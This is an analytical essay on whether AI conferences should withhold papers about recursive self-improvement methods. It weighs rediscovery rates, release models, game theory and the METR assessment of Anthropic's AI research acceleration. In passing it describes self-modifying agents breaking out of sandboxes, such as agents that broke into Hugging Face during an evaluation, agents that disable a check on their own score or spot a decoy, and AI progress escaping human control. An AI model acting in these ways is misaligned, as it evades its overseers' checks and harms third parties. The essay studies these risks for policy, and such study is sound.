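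Such a sandbox would have gaps. A team could do its exploratory runs elsewhere and use the official sandbox only for the final experiment, after fixing whatever had gone wrong. An agent might also recognise the decoy and leave it alone. Someone would have to maintain the software and take responsibility for its faults, and large companies would probably not want a conference's logging tools used with their unreleased models.

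If an agent copies files to a stranger's server, the server's owner may notice and can complain to the conference, even after publication. But if an agent fills its own laboratory's disks or disables a check on its own score, only the people writing the paper see it. The conference would then depend on the authors' honesty, and a penalty as heavy as ICML's would be hard to justify on a reviewer's suspicion alone.

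## Does withholding a paper delay anyone?

If a conference could recognise a dangerous self-improvement method and persuade its authors to withhold the paper, the length of the delay would depend on how soon someone else found the method, whether a preprint was already public, and whether the people of most concern needed the paper.

A request for delay that comes with the reviews is often too late, because the method may already be on arXiv. Authors would have to hold the paper back before posting it, when usually only they, their colleagues and perhaps a funder know that the method exists. A conference can influence that choice through what it rewards or requires, but it can't make the choice for them.

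### The wait for a rediscovery

How long withholding a paper delays others depends heavily on how many groups are working on the same problem. Suppose there are ten other groups, each with an independent 5% chance of finding the method in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the expected wait for rediscovery is about 2.5 months (1/0.40). With only two groups, the monthly chance falls to just under 10% and the expected wait rises to about 10 months.

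| Groups looking | Expected wait at 5% a month | Expected wait at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 10.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 10 | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |

These are waits until the first rediscovery, so they measure the delay to everyone only if the finder publishes. If no group published, each would have to find the method itself, which at a 5% chance per month would take 20 months on average, however many others were looking. A team that withholds its paper therefore delays ten competitors who publish by 2.5 months on average, while a norm that every group followed would delay each of them eight times as long. If one group broke the norm, the average wait for the others would fall to about 10 months, because each would get the method from its own work or from that group's paper, whichever came first.

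Nobody seems to have measured such rates for self-improvement methods. Replicating GPT-2 took about six months, but OpenAI had published a paper on the model, which gave the replicators more help than a team would get if the method were secret. Real groups also aren't independent. They read the same papers and rent the same language models, so one new model can make an idea feasible for all of them in the same week.

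### Attackers, defenders and self-improvement

Well before self-improvement papers became common, researchers were asking whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe asked this about AI research in 2020. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) explains that they list the factors that decide the answer, including whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place.

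Software flaws show how these factors work. If criminals already know about a flaw and the software's maker can fix it quickly, publishing it does little harm and protects many people. If nobody else is likely to find the flaw and no fix exists, publishing it mostly helps criminals. Between these extremes, a delay makes sense. Arora, Telang and Xu, whose work Commey also describes, calculated how long the delay should last to give the maker time to produce a patch.

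The account applies fairly well to the misuse of self-improvement methods. Someone could use a published loop to evolve an agent that is better at breaking into computers, and a defender could use it to find the weak points first. Well-funded attackers might not need the paper. Defending is slower, however, because a patch protects people only after someone has tested it, distributed it and persuaded them to install it.

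It carries over less well to accidents, where there may be no attacker. The OpenAI team whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, was running an evaluation. A sandbox is the obvious fix for a self-modifying agent, but the people running the agent have to install it, and it protects people elsewhere. Publishing the method with advice on containing it might still help, if the people running the agent follow that advice.

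The worry most specific to RSI is that AI development speeds up until people can't control it. A published method could contribute to this even if every reader were careful and well-meaning, and no patch could cancel the effect. The nearest equivalent to a patch would be for the method to speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Clune and others hope for this, but nobody has shown it.

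### A model of withholding

Commey models the question of delay mathematically. A laboratory has built a powerful AI system and must decide what to do with its weights. It can keep them and offer monitored access, give selected defenders an early copy and release the weights later, release them at once with safeguards, or release them with hardly any restrictions. Commey compares the results for sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic adversaries with few resources, and the many defenders who maintain and protect software.

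If the laboratory holds back, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for a substitute, for instance by developing one, stealing the weights or waiting for a competitor's release. Each group succeeds at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions. The model also assumes that the two searches are independent, that access is all or nothing, and that the laboratory sticks to its announced policy.

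The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and immediate release would raise its chance of having the capability by the same amount. After one year, that chance is 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, so the laboratory's restraint is more likely to have kept the capability from defenders than from adversaries. Commey proves a general version of this result: restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access over time exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. When defenders find substitutes faster, restriction favors them instead. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 82 percentage points to the adversaries' chance of having the capability after a year and only 22 to the defenders'.

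Faster adversaries don't by themselves make release the better policy. Opportunistic attackers usually have no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of it, and nobody can recall copied weights. In Commey's baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then release with safeguards, which narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and permanent control's share rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions. The assumed benefits of openness affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of the adversaries.

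A long head start can also be worth little. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one hardly more often. Supporters of staged publication would need to show that someone will use the months between stages to build a defence.

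There is little real evidence on the rates. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that, on tests of cyber skills, the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Commey cautions that a gap between release dates isn't the time a particular adversary needs. In the one case on the defenders' side, restrictions on hosted models hindered the victim, at least for a while. When Hugging Face tried to analyse July's attack on it, commercial models refused to process the real attack commands, and its staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines.

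### What changes when the subject is a paper

Anyone with suitable hardware can run released weights, but a reader has to turn a paper into a working system, which skilled and well-funded groups can do sooner. Commey looked at a similar situation by adding a delay between receiving weights and using them effectively. Immediate release with safeguards then beat the head start only if defenders overcame the delay sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Releasing working code with a paper shortens the delay for small groups, whether or not they are defenders.

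Withholding a paper also gives less protection than withholding weights. A rival who wants a substitute for a frontier model has to steal it or pay for a large training run, but one who wants a search rule may need only the right idea and a few weeks of experiments. Code that sandboxes itself by default is a rough equivalent of the built-in safeguards in Commey's model. A casual user will probably leave the sandbox on, but a determined one will remove it.

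Commey studies what people do with a finished model and leaves out how laboratories learn from each other, which is most of what research papers are for. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this learning with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It equals χa/σ, where a is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if the number is above 1, and the effect fades if it is below 1.

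Several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose there are two laboratories, and 60% of each one's gains carry over into its own next round of work while another 50% reach the other. Alone, each laboratory's gains would die out. But if both start with a gain of 1, each gains 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 in the next round, and the gains keep growing until progress gets harder.

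Burtsev compares closed laboratories with an open ecosystem. The best closed laboratory starts right at the threshold but shares little. In the open ecosystem, no laboratory reaches the threshold alone, but all of them share a lot. The open ecosystem has 20% less research effort, but it goes from a level labelled artificial general intelligence to one labelled superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose all the numbers for illustration, so the result shows only that sharing could matter this much.

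This helps the case for withholding in a way that the rediscovery example doesn't. Even if one paper advances the field by only a few weeks, the steady exchange of papers may be what keeps progress accelerating. But Burtsev also mentions shared software, common infrastructure and people changing jobs as links between laboratories, and these would remain if conferences restricted what they publish. The model also has no term for safety research, which depends on the same exchange of papers.

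### Going ahead because someone else will

Authors who doubt that withholding works may say that another group will publish anyway. The same reasoning comes up when companies or countries consider starting RSI, and Conitzer analyses it as a two-player game in which each player decides whether to start. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to that player and nothing to the other, while the expected damage, r, falls on both. If neither starts, both get 0.

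The payoffs when both players start depend on whether a second RSI process adds to the danger. If the risks add up, each player gets 1 − 2r. If, at the other extreme, a second process adds no risk, perhaps because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, each gets 1 − r. Conitzer works through r = 1/4, 3/4 and 3/2, and the ranges in the table come from the same payoffs.

| Expected damage, r | If the risks add up | If a second process adds no risk |
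|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both are better off | Both start, and both are better off |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma: both start, though both would prefer that neither did | Both start, and both are better off |
| Above 1 | Neither starts, since starting hurts even the player who does it | Stag Hunt: each does best by copying the other |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by starting, whether or not the other does, so at r = 3/4 both start and end up with −1/2 instead of 0. In the Stag Hunt, neither wants to start alone, but a player who expects the other to start has no reason to hold back, because the danger will be there anyway. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other might as well too. Conitzer thinks people could end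 up in this bad outcome through habit, after years of lighting smaller candles safely.

Publication looks more like the flammable house than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because once one paper has made a method public, a second adds little risk. Researchers whose own share of the harm would outweigh the credit for publishing would hold back if they trusted others to do the same. A rule shared by the main venues could supply that trust, and it would need little enforcement because these researchers would not gain by being the only ones to break it.

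For most self-improvement papers, though, authors would reasonably think that the harm they would suffer themselves is much smaller than the credit they would get for publishing. Most of the people a dangerous method could hurt will never write a paper and are not players in the game. Authors would then gain by breaking the rule even if everyone else kept it, so venues would need penalties. Conitzer's model also leaves out the race for priority, which gives researchers another reason not to wait. Nobody knows how large r is, as Conitzer stresses about RSI itself.

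### Research that stays inside companies

Publication norms matter little for groups that neither publish their methods nor need other people's. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that several leading laboratories say AI now writes most of their new code. No system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. But no company, including the frontier laboratories and the main hardware vendors, systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The RAND team also warns that research agents inside laboratories have access to the most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one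 could subtly influence later systems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed look inside a company so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned article on a news site, the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and included about fifteen interviews.

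METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but with a wide margin of error. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of a standard index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

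METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. METR also notes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement.

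Much of the evidence concerned models that outsiders couldn't have studied. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure partly because it counted newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still claim the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

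### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He says that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

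Anthropic's redactions are one of the few signs that a leading company thinks withholding delays its rivals. If every competitor already knew what was driving the speed-up, Anthropic would have little reason to hide it. But a company preparing to go public has other reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Critics mostly attacked the evidence. Hyperdimensional names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. Both work for Anthropic's competitors but wrote in a personal capacity. Their doubts show a drawback of the redactions, since a reader who suspects that spending on computing explains the results can't examine the data that would settle the question.

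METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, found that the company's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. None of these documents went through a conference, so peer reviewers had no chance to raise these points.

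### Whom venue rules would slow

Conference rules would not have applied to the work METR examined, because Anthropic built and used the models internally. A venue can set conditions only for people who want to publish there. That includes company researchers, such as the Meta staff who worked on *Hyperagents*, but a company that disliked the conditions could write a blog post instead or publish nothing.

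On this evidence, withholding may mainly slow academics, who are the least able to cause the harm that supporters of withholding fear. If a university group kept a search rule to itself, other universities would have to do without it, while the companies with the most capable models carried on with their own methods. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge companies' claims.

One could also reasonably conclude that withholding a paper does delay people, because the leading companies aren't the only ones building self-modifying agents. Start-ups, open-weight developers and university groups depend heavily on published methods. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, built on the work of Zhang and colleagues. Any of these groups could run a loop that escapes its sandbox, and some would take fewer precautions than a large company. If they are a few months behind the leaders and use papers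 to catch up, restricting papers could lengthen the gap. The leading companies read conference papers too, so a method discovered at a university would reach them more slowly if it were withheld.

How much venue rules help depends on the harm they are meant to prevent. A rule at NeurIPS or ICLR would have almost no direct effect on the risk that the most capable system in the world escapes human control, and outside evaluators with access to companies would do more. Venue rules are more useful against the risk that hundreds of groups will run poorly contained agents, because they cover a good share of the people involved. They could delay the spread of a method by months if few groups are close to finding it and its authors haven't posted a preprint.

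A delay may also become more useful as AI speeds up research. If AI doubles the pace, a three-month delay holds back as much progress as a six-month delay did before. But the same assistance would help other groups find the method sooner. In the example of the ten groups, doubling each group's monthly chance of finding it from 5% to 10% cuts the expected wait from 2.5 months to 1.5, which is less time than a conference takes to review a paper.
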